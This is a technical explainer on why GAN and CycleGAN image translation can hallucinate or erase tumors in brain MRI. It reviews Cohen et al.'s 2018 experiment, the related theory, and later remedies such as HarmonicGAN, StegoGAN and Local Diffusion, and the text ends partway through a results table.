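# How distribution-matching losses add and remove tumors in translated medical images

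## What the training objectives ask for and what they leave open

Medical image translation means using one kind of image of a patient to compute the image that another kind of scan would have produced. For example, a neural network may turn one type of MRI scan into another, or into a CT scan. The network learns from examples, and several widely used training methods reward it when its outputs, taken together, look like a collection of real images of the desired kind. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed that a network trained this way can add tumors to images of healthy brains and remove them from images of brains with tumors. Researchers call such an error a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false feature in an output or the plausible absence of a real one. A translation is faithful when it agrees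 with what is true of that particular patient.

### The images, and why anyone would compute them

An MRI scanner can record the same tissue with different settings, called sequences, which change how bright each tissue appears. On a T1 image, fat is bright and watery tissue is dark, so the anatomy stands out and a tumor or swelling tends to appear as a darker patch. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) suppresses the signal from the fluid in and around the brain, while swollen tissue stays bright. *Modeling Tumor-Associated Edema in Gliomas during Anti-Angiogenic Therapy* explains that in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, most of that bright area is leaked fluid and does not necessarily show where the tumor cells are. Translating FLAIR to T1 therefore takes more than recoloring the image. Where the FLAIR image doesn't determine the value of a T1 pixel, the translation model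 has to fill it in from what it learned in training.

Hospitals usually want four sequences for a brain tumor: T1 with and without a contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR. They often get fewer because scanning is slow and expensive, some patients are claustrophobic or cannot lie still, and a metal implant may rule out a scan altogether, according to *Brain Tumour Removing and Missing Modality Generation using 3D WDM* (2024). Yet most of the best programs for outlining tumors need all four sequences as input, according to *A single model for glioblastoma segmentation with and without T2-FLAIR*. An obvious solution is to compute the missing sequence. *Predictive radiomics for evaluation of cancer immune signature in glioblastoma* did this for 66 patients who had no FLAIR scan, but used the computed images only to train its model, not to test it.

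The reason for computing CT images from MRI scans comes from radiotherapy. Planners use the electron densities from CT to calculate the dose, but MRI shows soft tissue much better, so many patients have both scans. *Application of synthetic computed tomography based on a deep learning model* notes that aligning the two scans can introduce errors of up to 5 mm. A CT image computed from the MRI scan doesn't need to be aligned with it.

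A translator can learn from paired data, which hold both kinds of image for the same patient and slice, or from unpaired data, which are two unmatched collections. Large paired collections exist for MRI, such as the training set in *BraSyn 2023 challenge* (2024), which has 1,251 scans with all four sequences. Pairs of MRI and CT are harder to get because the scans come from two machines and the patient moves in between. If the two images are slightly misaligned, the network trains on a wrong target. Wolterink, Dinkla and colleagues (2017) gave this as their reason for dropping the pairing in *Deep MR to CT Synthesis using Unpaired Data*. Using brain scans of 24 patients, they found that a model trained on unpaired images came closer to the real CT scans than a comparable model trained on pairs. Unpaired images are also plentiful, since any hospital archive has thousands. These advantages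 explain why medical researchers took up CycleGAN within months of its publication.

### Four objectives

Cohen and colleagues compare four training objectives, or losses. In the formulas below, $A$ is the set of source images (here FLAIR) and $B$ is the set of target images (here T1). $a$ and $b$ are single images from those sets, $f$ is the translator from source to target, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average.

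**GAN.** A generative adversarial network pairs the translator with a second network, the discriminator $D$, which takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1: the estimated probability that the image is a real member of $B$. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{b\sim B}[\log D(b)] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}[\log(1-D(f(a)))],$$

which is high when real T1 images score near 1 and translated ones near 0. Training adjusts the translator to minimize

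$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}[-\log D(f(a))],$$

which is low when translated images score near 1. The two take turns, and in the ideal case they end where the discriminator can do no better than guess. This is a distribution-matching loss: it is at its best when the outputs, taken together, are statistically indistinguishable from $B$. Neither formula compares $f(a)$ with $a$. Any T1 image will do for any patient, provided that the whole set of outputs has the right make-up, and Cohen and colleagues point out that the source images could as well be random noise.

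**CycleGAN.** Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, were well aware of this. They wrote that infinitely many mappings produce the same distribution of outputs, and they designed CycleGAN to narrow the choice. It adds a translator $g$ that runs backwards, from target to source, and a penalty on the round trip:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[-\log D(f(a)) + |g(f(a))-a|\big].$$

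The second term, the cycle loss, is zero when translating an image with $f$ and back with $g$ restores every pixel. The full method also gives $g$ its own discriminator, trained on $A$, and adds a second cycle that starts from $b$. Zhu and colleagues gave the cycle terms ten times the weight of the adversarial ones. The outputs of $f$ are still compared with $B$ as a group, and no term compares $f(a)$ with the patient's true T1 image, which the training data need not contain.

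**Conditional GAN (CondGAN).** Here the discriminator receives the source image along with its translation, and it learns from real pairs. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim (A,B)}[\log D(b,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}[\log(1-D(f(a),a))],$$

while the translator minimizes $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}[-\log D(f(a),a)]$. This is a much stricter demand. A good T1 image of the wrong patient no longer passes, because the discriminator can score the mismatch. With a perfect discriminator and unlimited data, only translations that fit their source would survive. Real discriminators have limited capacity, and Cohen and colleagues argue that the make-up of $B$ influences how that capacity is spent: a feature that is common in the target collection may get more of it, and a rare one less.

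**L1.** The oldest approach has no discriminator at all. It minimizes the average absolute pixel difference from the true paired image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim (A,B)}\,\|f(a)-b\|_1.$$

$B$ now provides the correct output for each patient. Because the network predicts each pixel from the part of the source image around it, the overall proportion of tumors in $B$ matters little as long as some tumor pixels occur. If none occur, the network can't learn what a tumor should look like in T1 and fails when a source image contains one. L1 also produces blur where the source image leaves several outputs possible, because a compromise between them gives the smallest average error. *Deep CT to MR Synthesis using Paired and Unpaired Data* (2018) aimed to reduce this blur, among other drawbacks of paired training. Sharper images are much of the reason to use an adversarial loss despite its risks.

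### When the tumor shares differ

The tumor share of a collection is the percentage of its images that contain a tumor. Suppose the source collection has 100 images, 50 of them with a tumor, and the target collection has a tumor share of 80%. A translator that matches the target perfectly must output 80 images with tumors, so it must add a tumor to at least 30 healthy inputs, even if it preserves every real tumor. If it erases five real tumors, it must add one to 35 healthy inputs. If the target share is 0%, it must erase all 50 real tumors. In general, when the source and target shares are $p$ and $q$, a perfect match changes the diagnosis of at least a fraction $|p-q|$ of the inputs.

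The error approaches the full 30 as the match improves, so it does not come from a fault in training. A theorem in the neighboring field of domain adaptation has the same form. Domain adaptation methods try to reuse a classifier on a new dataset by finding features with similar distributions in the old and new data. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a lower bound on the combined error of any such method when the classes occur in different proportions in the two datasets, and the bound rises as the alignment improves.

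Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2020) describe the effect outside medicine in *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics*. They translated street scenes from a video game into the style of photographs of German cities. The photographs contain more trees than the game does, and translation models turned patches of sky into vegetation. They argue that unpaired datasets normally differ in content, since two collections match only if someone has built them to match. Hospital archives are unlikely to be an exception, since a larger share of scans will show tumors at a cancer center than at a general clinic.

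### When the tumor shares are equal

Balancing the two collections removes this pressure, but wrong translations can still score well. Suppose both collections have 50 tumor images and 50 healthy ones, and a translator gives every healthy patient a T1 image with a tumor and every tumor patient a healthy one. Its outputs still contain 50 of each, so they can match the target. If the backward translator reverses the exchange and recovers each original image, the cycle loss is zero. The two translators can then fully meet the CycleGAN objective even though every diagnosis is wrong.

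Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, raised the same puzzle using handbags and shoes. A translator might turn every striped bag into a checkered shoe and every checkered bag into a striped shoe, and this swap need not increase either the matching terms or the cycle terms of the loss.

*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) turned such examples into a general theorem about symmetries of the data, which the paper calls automorphisms of the probability space. A symmetry here is a reversible map $\varphi$ from source images to source images that can change individual images but leaves their overall distribution the same. The exchange of healthy and sick would be one such map.

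Now take a perfect solution, a pair $f$ and $g$ with zero CycleGAN loss, and build a new pair:

$$f' = f\circ\varphi, \qquad g' = \varphi^{-1}\circ g.$$

The new forward translator first applies the symmetry and then translates as before. The new backward translator translates as before and then undoes the symmetry. Each part of the loss is still zero:

- *Forward matching.* Since $\varphi(a)$ has the same distribution as $a$, the outputs $f(\varphi(a))$ have the same distribution as $f(a)$, which is that of the target.
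- *Backward matching.* The outputs $g(b)$ follow the source distribution, and $\varphi^{-1}$ leaves that distribution unchanged.
- *Cycle from the source.* $g'(f'(a)) = \varphi^{-1}(g(f(\varphi(a)))) = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(a)) = a$.
- *Cycle from the target.* $f'(g'(b)) = f(\varphi(\varphi^{-1}(g(b)))) = f(g(b)) = b$.

The new solution $f\circ\varphi$ also differs from $f$, because if they were equal, applying $g$ to both would show that $\varphi$ changes nothing, contrary to the assumption. Moriakov and colleagues also prove the converse, that any two perfect solutions $f$ and $f'$ are related by exactly one symmetry, $\varphi = g\circ f'$. There are therefore as many perfect solutions as the data have symmetries, and at most one of them is the translation a doctor would want.

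The distribution of real images has infinitely many symmetries if any part of it is continuous, because one can always exchange two regions of equal probability. A network might be unable to learn a highly discontinuous exchange, so smooth symmetries matter more. Moriakov and colleagues show that these exist whenever a smooth, reversible network could generate the images from Gaussian noise. Rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged, and each rotation corresponds to a smooth rearrangement of the images that preserves their distribution.

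### The identity loss

Zhu and colleagues had suggested an extra term, the identity loss, to stop unwanted shifts in color. In the form that Moriakov and colleagues analyze, it penalizes each translator for changing its input at all, with a weight $\alpha_{\mathrm{id}}$. This ought to count against needless rearrangement. Their bound on the total loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ext}}$, with the identity term included, shows how little it may achieve:

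$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ext}}(f\circ\varphi,\ \varphi^{-1}\circ g)\ \le\ \max(C,1)\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ext}}(f,g)\ +\ 2\,\alpha_{\mathrm{id}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\|\varphi(a)-a\|.$$

$C$ measures how strongly $\varphi^{-1}$ can stretch the distance between two images. The last term is the extra loss from the symmetry, which depends on how far $\varphi$ moves an image on average. When the two domains look alike, a correct translator changes little, so its own identity loss is small and the extra loss is noticeable by comparison. Between FLAIR and T1, a correct translator has to change almost every pixel. Its identity loss is already large, so the user has to choose a small weight, and the extra loss from a symmetry may be slight by comparison. A small tumor occupies few pixels, so a symmetry that only added and removed small tumors would move images very little. The identity loss would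 therefore be weakest in the case that matters to the patient.

In the first of two experiments, Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into itself. The natural solution is to leave each digit unchanged. Using a separate classifier on the outputs, they found that the networks had instead learned something close to a fixed permutation of the digits, in which, for instance, 2 became 6 and 6 became 2. So training can find a symmetry that is smooth enough for a network to learn.

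The second experiment used brain scans from BRATS2015, a public tumor data set, to test whether the loss could detect a left–right reversal. The networks translated between T1 and FLAIR, and the researchers then mirrored the outputs. With no identity loss, mirroring raised the CycleGAN loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, while agreement with the true T1 images, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic scale on which higher is better), fell from 26.2 to 15.6. With an identity weight of 10, the loss was much more sensitive to mirroring, rising from 0.46 to 2.31. But the signal-to-noise ratio of the normal outputs rose only to 27.1, and heavier weights did not improve it further. Mirroring is easy to detect with the identity loss because it moves many pixels at once.

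### Meeting the cycle requirement without its purpose

The cycle loss is meant to make a translation keep the source image's content in visible form, but the backward translator can restore the source even when some of that content is not visible in the translation. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found this in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, after training a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed plain gray at that spot, but the photograph reconstructed from the map had the dots in exactly the same places.

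The generated map still contained the information. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast, areas that had looked uniform turned out to contain a fine texture, which was weaker in a real map treated the same way. Adding random noise with an amplitude of about 3 on the 256-level brightness scale, too faint to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could. Ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied slowly across the image did little harm. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint signal of high spatial frequency, and little was in the visible map.

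Chu and colleagues trace this to the data. One map fits a vast number of photographs, which differ in the color of roofs or the position of trees, so no honest map contains enough to recover the right photograph. The objective demands exact recovery anyway, and because both translators train together, one can learn to write a code that the other learns to read. (StegoGAN, a later method, makes deliberate use of this hidden information.)

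The same thing could happen in the tumor example when the target share is 0%. The forward translator must produce 50 healthy-looking T1 images from patients with tumors, and the backward translator must restore those tumors. A trace too faint for a radiologist to see would satisfy both terms. Chu and colleagues did not work with medical images, but Cohen and colleagues cite their finding as one reason cycle consistency does not guarantee a correct mapping.

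### How far the theory reaches

These arguments show that a wrong translator can have a loss as low as the right one, or lower when the tumor shares differ, so a low loss is not evidence of faithfulness. They do not establish how often training ends at a wrong translator. In the BRATS2015 test without identity loss, the objective barely distinguished a brain from its mirror image, yet the networks still produced brains the right way round. Their architecture had direct connections that carry detail from input to output, while the network that permuted the digits had none. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that architecture has a large influence.

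Galanti and colleagues propose that translation often succeeds because the right mapping tends to be the simplest one that matches the target distribution, and researchers choose networks just large enough to learn it but too small to learn more complex alternatives. In their toy example, which maps one line segment onto another, infinitely many mappings preserve the distribution, but a network with two hidden units can express only the direct mapping and its mirror image. Simplicity doesn't determine which of these two the network learns. It also doesn't help when the share of images with tumors differs between the source and target sets, because a translator that neither adds nor removes tumors then fails to match the target distribution, however simple it is.

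*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) shows that the ambiguity persists in flow matching, a newer technique that moves images along continuous paths and needs no discriminator. The ambiguity disappears, under stated conditions, if one translator has to match several labeled subgroups separately. For brain scans, this could mean matching healthy images to healthy ones and tumor images to tumor ones, which would also remove the training reward for changing the share of images with tumors. This would require labeling every image first, and it would not protect conditions that nobody had labeled.

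Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) prove in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that a single correct pair is enough to identify the correct translation, provided that each part of the source image influences only a limited part of the target image. When rotating handwritten digits by 90 degrees, their method had an average error of 0.20, against 0.60 for CycleGAN, which often changed one digit into another. The harder task of turning outlines of shoes into photographs took ten pairs. But their theorem assumes that the target collection is exactly what a correct translation of the source collection would produce. That assumption fails if 50% of the source images and 80% of the target images show tumors.

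## The 2018 experiment on brain MRI

Cohen and colleagues first made their case in a short abstract, *How to Cure Cancer (in images) with Unpaired Image Translation*, in the 2018 *Scientific program* of MIDL, a conference on deep learning for medical images. They argued that unpaired methods such as CycleGAN can change a diagnosis, especially when the source and target collections contain different proportions of sick people. They also objected that recent papers aimed to produce images for doctors to read. The abstract covers only unpaired methods and reports no experiment.

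The full paper appeared the same year at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. It extended the argument to paired methods and added a controlled test. The researchers chose what share of the target images contained tumors, trained a translator on those images, and checked whether the share affected the apparent diagnosis of new images.

### Simulated tumors in half a brain

The experiment used 1,700 image slices, half with a tumor and half without, from the synthetic part of BRATS 2013. The makers of the data set used a program to grow a virtual tumor in anatomical maps of healthy people, including the swelling around it and the distortion of nearby tissue. The program then computed how the result would look in each MRI sequence. Cohen and colleagues chose these data because the tumors are easy to see, anyone can download the images, and every FLAIR slice has a true T1 counterpart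 to compare with a translation.

Every simulated brain contains a tumor, but usually on one side only. To get images without tumors, the researchers kept only the right half of each brain. They later released a version of the data. According to its download page, Academic Torrents' *BRATS2013 Tumor-NoTumor Dataset (T-NT)*, an image counts as a tumor image if the tumor fills at least 1% of the brain's pixels. "Healthy" images can therefore contain a small amount of tumor, even in a target collection with a nominal tumor share of 0%.

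The released version of the dataset has 2,125 training images and 1,415 test images, compared with 1,400 and 300 in the paper. The images come from 50 simulated patients, 30 for training and 20 for testing, with no patient in both groups, so a model is never tested on a brain it saw in training. If the experiment used the same division, its 300 test images came from at most 20 brains. Many would be nearby slices of the same brain, so they would provide less evidence than images from 300 separate patients.

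### Three losses and eleven tumor shares

Of the 300 test images, 53% had a tumor. Cohen and colleagues built their training collections from the other 1,400 images and compared three of the four losses: CycleGAN, the conditional GAN and L1. They trained 33 models, 11 for each loss, to turn FLAIR into T1. Across each set of 11, the share of T1 training images with a tumor ranged from 0% to 100%. They did not train a plain GAN, whose loss does not reward using the source image.

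For CycleGAN, 50% of the source images always showed a tumor, whatever the share in the target images. In paired training the two shares must be equal because each pair shows the same slice, so if 80% of the T1 images show a tumor, 80% of the FLAIR images do too.

The comparison between losses is therefore uneven. At a target share of 80%, CycleGAN could match its target only by adding tumors, while the conditional GAN could do so by translating every training image correctly. If CycleGAN does worse, the cause may be its loss, its lack of pairs or the mismatch between its two collections, and the experiment cannot separate these. The comparison is fairest at 50%, where all three methods had balanced collections, although CycleGAN still had no pairs. The conditional GAN and L1 are easier to compare because both learned from paired images, with the same share of tumor images in the source and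 target.

Still, the mismatch is realistic, since separately gathered collections normally differ in their make-up, and Cohen and colleagues set up the CycleGAN runs to simulate this difference. Their experiment is therefore a better test of what can happen when people use each method in its usual way than of the loss formulas alone.

### A classifier in place of a doctor

The researchers used a classifier to check the translated images for tumors, though ideally a radiologist would have read every image. The classifier, a small neural network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, labels a T1 image as healthy or as showing a tumor. It was right on 80% of the test set. The researchers ran it on the outputs of all 33 models and reported the results separately for test images with and without a real tumor. Otherwise, they could have missed a model that added tumors to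 some images and removed them from a similar number of others.

At 80% accuracy, the classifier mislabels about 60 of 300 images. Even a perfect translator would appear to add and remove some tumors, so the classifier's percentages are not counts of hallucinations. The important comparison is whether these percentages change with the tumor share of the target, since the classifier and the test images were the same throughout. Random classifier errors would make a real trend look flatter. For example, if the classifier were right on 80% of healthy images and 80% of tumor images, a rise in the true share of tumors in the outputs from 0% to 100% would appear as a rise from 20% to 80%.

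A more serious worry is that translated images may differ from real ones in ways unrelated to tumors. A classifier can react to a change in brightness or texture that a radiologist would never mistake for disease. If such changes varied with the tumor share, they could by themselves produce a trend in the classifier's results.

For their second measure, which does not depend on the classifier, Cohen and colleagues computed each test image's average pixel error against the true T1 image. L1 training minimizes this quantity, so the measure favors L1. Adding or removing a large tumor should raise the error, but the average does not show where the error is. A tumor that covers 2% of an image and is wrong by 50 gray levels adds one level to the average, as much as an error of one level across the whole image, which nobody would notice.

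### What happened to the tumors

With CycleGAN, the more tumors there were among the target T1 training images, the more test images the classifier labeled as tumors, although the test images never changed. The paper presents these results as charts, without a table of percentages, and describes CycleGAN's change in labels as the most dramatic of the three.

The translated images are consistent with the classifier's results. A CycleGAN trained with only healthy T1 images removed tumors from the brains of sick patients, and one trained with only tumor images added tumors to healthy brains. Cohen and colleagues also show how all 33 models translated one tumor slice and one healthy slice. In the outputs of both GAN methods, a tumor gradually appears and grows as the tumor share rises. The classifier was therefore probably not reacting only to brightness or texture, at least in the slices they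 chose to show.

*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of GANs in cancer imaging, attributes such errors to the discriminator. If tumors are more common in the target collection, the discriminator can learn to treat a tumor as a sign that an image is real, and the translator then gets a better score by adding one.

The conditional GAN gave steadier diagnoses, as expected when the discriminator receives the source image. Its pixel error, however, changed with the tumor share. Cohen and colleagues took this as a sign that the composition of the training data was influencing the translations. Steady diagnoses do not prove that the tumors were unaltered, because a label with only two values cannot show whether a tumor has shrunk or grown. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* similarly concludes that paired translation was more stable than CycleGAN but that some hallucinations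 probably still occurred.

L1 was the most consistent of the three. Its error was high only when a model trained solely on healthy images, which gave it no examples of tumor tissue, had to translate an image with a tumor. A model trained only on tumor images could still translate healthy ones well. The researchers' explanation is that every tumor image also contains healthy tissue, from which the network could learn how such tissue looks in T1.

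L1 therefore failed for lack of examples, whereas CycleGAN changed diagnoses even when both of its collections contained plenty of tumors. A larger and more varied training set would help L1, but only for diseases already recorded. In their presentation slides, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that new diseases will appear tomorrow that are absent from all of today's training data.

### Weak points in the design

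Cohen and colleagues call their opening example, the pair of CycleGANs trained with 0% and 100% tumors, a caricature. Nobody building a translator for a cancer clinic would deliberately leave out every tumor. A dataset without tumors is more plausible when the images come from healthy volunteers, or when the disease is rare and nobody has checked for it. The nine tumor percentages in between matter more for ordinary practice, and the effect was gradual across them. The paper does not identify a difference in percentages small enough to be harmless.

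There was also only one model for each combination of loss and tumor share. Training a network involves chance, for example in its starting values, so two runs with the same data and settings can produce different models. In *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self-training*, Sallé, Andrade-Miranda and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn contrast-enhanced T1 scans into T2 scans of patients with vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumor on the nerve for balance. When they trained it three times with identical settings, the same tumor looked different each time. They add that researchers commonly train several models and keep the one whose results look best, which hides this variation from readers.

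CycleGAN's labels moved in a consistent direction across 11 separately trained models, which chance is unlikely to explain. In *Harmonic Unpaired Image-to-image Translation*, Zhang, Pfister and Li (2019) also found CycleGAN adding and removing tumors on the same task. The evidence on the conditional GAN is weaker. Cohen and colleagues report that its pixel error changed from one tumor share to another, but without repeated runs, we can't know how much it would have varied at a fixed share. The growing tumors in their example images are better evidence of bias, but they come from two slices.

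The simulated tumors are a further limitation, which the researchers acknowledge in their slides. In their data the tumor sits in an otherwise healthy brain, whereas they note that in a real patient the entire brain is sick. The simulation made the experiment possible, because the half without a tumor could pass for a healthy brain. But it also meant that the two kinds of image differed mainly in one conspicuous feature, the tumor. Real tumors come with subtler changes elsewhere, from the disease or its treatment. The experiment provides no evidence on whether those changes would help a translator recognize that a tumor belongs in the image or would be further details for it to lose.

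The researchers also tested only a subset of loss terms, according to the slides, although most methods are combinations of these. Developers often add further terms to the basic CycleGAN loss, and the researchers did not test whether any of those additions would have protected the tumors.

### What the researchers recommended

The abstract for MIDL advises against using translated images for medical interpretation until someone finds a way to keep their features accurate. The MICCAI paper repeats this advice and adds that doctors should not interpret such images "without proper tools to verify the translation process." The slides state more bluntly that image translation by distribution matching should not be used for direct interpretation, and they include the remark "I doubt it" next to the question of how to guarantee a correct translation.

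The recommendation covers both paired and unpaired methods. The experiment directly supports it for CycleGAN, but the case for the conditional GAN relies more on the general argument that nothing in the training guarantees a faithful output, together with the example images and the changes in pixel error. The recommendation is still a reasonable precaution, because a hospital would need the translation only when it lacked the true T1 image, and without that image a doctor cannot tell whether a translated one is wrong.

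Cohen and colleagues accept some uses of these losses. One is data augmentation, which means adding artificial images to the training data of another program, such as one that classifies scans or outlines tumors. Their slides also list learning better features from unlabeled images and correcting the predictions of other models. In these uses, developers can test the finished program on real scans before anyone relies on it, and the test can reveal any harm the artificial images have done.

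Erased tumors also cause problems in augmentation. A translated image normally keeps the label of its source, so if the translator has erased the tumor, the program learns to find a tumor where there is none. Sallé and colleagues found that the variation between their CycleGAN runs made the resulting tumor-outlining programs worse. They therefore artificially varied the brightness of the tumors in the translated images, so that the program would depend less on how tumors looked in any one CycleGAN's output.

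## Later tests on other models and attempted remedies

The 2018 experiment did not settle whether CycleGAN adds and removes tumors only when the training collections are mismatched, or whether an extra loss term could protect the tumors. Zhang and colleagues studied both questions a year later. Their CycleGAN added and erased tumors even though it was trained with a tumor share of 50%. Unequal shares can cause the error, but this result shows that they are not required for it, which fits the symmetry argument.

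### A penalty for treating similar patches differently

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed, HarmonicGAN, adds a term to CycleGAN's loss that compares small patches within one image. If two patches look alike before translation, they should look alike afterwards. For a FLAIR image $a$, the forward translator $f$ and the backward translator $g$, the term is

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(a)\,\mathrm{dist}\big(f(a)_i,f(a)_j\big)+\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(f(a))\,\mathrm{dist}\big(g(f(a))_i,g(f(a))_j\big).$$

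Here $a_i$ is patch number $i$, and the weight $w_{ij}(a)=\exp(-\mathrm{dist}(a_i,a_j)/\sigma^2)$ is near 1 for patches that look alike and near 0 for those that don't. One version of the method compares the brightness histograms of 8-by-8-pixel squares, and another compares features from a network trained on everyday photographs.

The sum on the left penalizes added tumors. A healthy brain contains many patches of similar tissue, and if the translator turns one of them into tumor, it no longer matches the rest. The sum on the right penalizes erased tumors. When the translator replaces a tumor with healthy tissue, that area looks like other healthy tissue in T1, but the cycle loss requires $g$ to turn only that area back into a tumor. A trace too faint to see can satisfy the cycle loss, but it barely changes how similar the patches look, so the penalty remains.

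On 300 test slices, the mean squared error of FLAIR-to-T1 translation fell from 674 with CycleGAN to 217 with HarmonicGAN. Zhang and colleagues also showed one radiologist 100 real images, each followed by translations from CycleGAN, HarmonicGAN and DistanceGAN, a method that tries to preserve the distances between whole images rather than between patches. The radiologist rated each translation from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to lead to the same diagnosis as the real image. HarmonicGAN averaged 4.00 and CycleGAN 1.68. The radiologist preferred HarmonicGAN's image in 95 cases and DistanceGAN's in none.

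Zhang and colleagues show that the patch penalty makes translations much more accurate when the collections are balanced, but this does not support their conclusion that they have solved the problem. They did not test the mismatch behind the 2018 results, where the patch penalty would oppose the discriminator's reward for changing the tumor share but not remove it. They also do not report how many tumors were added or erased.

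### Separating out what the source lacks

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested an unbalanced case in which every source image is healthy and many target images show tumors. CycleGAN's forward translator has to read a hidden trace, like the one Chu and colleagues found, to restore those tumors at the end of the cycle, so it learns to draw tumors.

StegoGAN moves the hidden information into a separate channel. A small added network scores the internal features of each target image by whether they have a counterpart in the source domain. The backward translator uses only the features with a counterpart, and training adds faint noise to its output to destroy any hidden trace. The remaining features, which should include the tumor, go straight to the forward translator for the reconstruction. During training, the forward translator also receives features of this kind when it translates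 a healthy source image, so it can satisfy the discriminator without inventing a tumor. After training, it runs without these features, and its output should contain only what the source image supports.

For the medical test, Wu and colleagues adapted the 2018 protocol to BraTS 2018, which contains scans of real patients. They trained on 800 healthy source images, meaning images with no tumor pixels, and 800 target images, 60% of which had a tumor. The 335 test pairs were also healthy, so any tumor in a translation had to be false. A pretrained tumor detector found false tumors at a rate of 22.7% for CycleGAN and 4.2% for StegoGAN. If CycleGAN had matched the target distribution perfectly, 60% of its outputs would have had tumors, so it fell well short of a perfect match unless the detector missed many. The paper doesn't report the detector's rate on the real images, so some of the 4.2% may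 be the detector's own false alarms.

Wu and colleagues reported MRI results for only one tumor share, but they varied the mismatch in a parallel test on aerial photographs and maps. As the share of target maps with highways rose from 0% to 65%, all five competing methods drew more false highways. StegoGAN drew none at any share. The gradual effect that Cohen and colleagues found with CycleGAN on brain scans therefore also occurs with other methods and other kinds of images.

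No test image had a tumor, so the experiment cannot show whether StegoGAN preserves real ones. It also omits the more common mismatch in which tumors occur in both domains but at different rates, such as 50% and 80%. StegoGAN is built to separate features that the source domain lacks. The method also needs tuning. Wu and colleagues report that a stronger limit on the separate channel makes the images look better but lets more false features through.

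The paper is inconsistent about the direction of translation. Its data description gives healthy T1 images as the source and FLAIR as the target, but the heading of its results table gives FLAIR to T1. The data description is probably right, because a figure caption describes the false tumors as white areas, which fits FLAIR better than T1. If so, the test ran in the opposite direction from the 2018 experiment.

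### A diffusion model trained on healthy brains

HarmonicGAN and StegoGAN both build on CycleGAN. Many newer translators are diffusion models, which need no discriminator. During training, the developer adds random noise to a real target image, and the network learns to recover the clean image using the patient's source image as a guide. To translate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

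Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion*, trained such a model on only healthy brain images to turn T1 into FLAIR. When they gave it a T1 image with a tumor, it replaced the tumor with healthy white matter.

This failure has a different cause from CycleGAN's. Neither the source nor the target training images contained tumors, and the loss compared each output with the true FLAIR image. The model had no examples of tumors, which is also why L1 failed in 2018. The experiment shows that a model trained without a discriminator can still lose a disease missing from its training data, but it doesn't test what happens when the source and target sets have different shares of tumors.

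Kim and colleagues suspected that the healthy surroundings influence how the model fills in an unfamiliar region. Their method, Local Diffusion, requires no retraining of the diffusion model. An anomaly detector compares the source image with stored features of healthy images and marks unfamiliar areas. The diffusion model then generates the marked region and the rest of the brain separately. The method merges the two before the last steps, which remove the remaining noise from the whole image and hide the seam. Merging late is safer because false structures arise mainly in the early and middle steps.

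Kim and colleagues ran a tumor-outlining program on the translated images and scored its outlines with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the true tumor to 1 for a perfect match. The score rose from 0.194 to 0.590. The abstract reports a 40% reduction in misdiagnosis without defining it, but the figure matches the 0.396 rise in the Dice coefficient. A reported 25% reduction for photographs of industrial products also roughly matches a rise in classification accuracy, from 58.4% to 85.0%. The experiments included no diagnoses by doctors, so the 40% describes how well a program outlined tumors.

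Local Diffusion's result also depends on the anomaly detector. With regions marked by hand, the Dice coefficient reached 0.670, and small shifts in the boundary changed the output noticeably. If the detector finds nothing unusual, the method reverts to ordinary diffusion, the process that erased the tumors, so it helps only with tumors that a separate program can find in the source image.

Some researchers deliberately remove disease from scans to locate it. Siddiquee, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning Fixed Points in Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN to turn any scan into a healthy one, which they call virtual healing. Subtracting the healed image from the original reveals the diseased area. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, takes a similar approach with a cycle-consistent GAN. The review *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) identifies twelve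 diffusion studies that replace lesions with healthy-looking tissue. Users of the subtraction methods still have the original scan and know that the healthy one is artificial.

### Why realism scores overlook false tumors

Developers often judge generated images by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network called Inception, trained on everyday photographs, converts every image into a list of features. The developer computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$), and then

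$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower value means that the two collections are more alike. Like the GAN loss, FID compares collections, and nothing in it connects an output with its patient. The results of Wu and colleagues on healthy brains show how little it can reveal about false tumors:

| Method | Pixel error (RMSE) | FID | False-tumor rate (%) |
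|---|---|---|---|
| DRIT | 53.0 | 123.4 | 41.2 |
| CUT | 39.8 | 103.9 | 23.0 |
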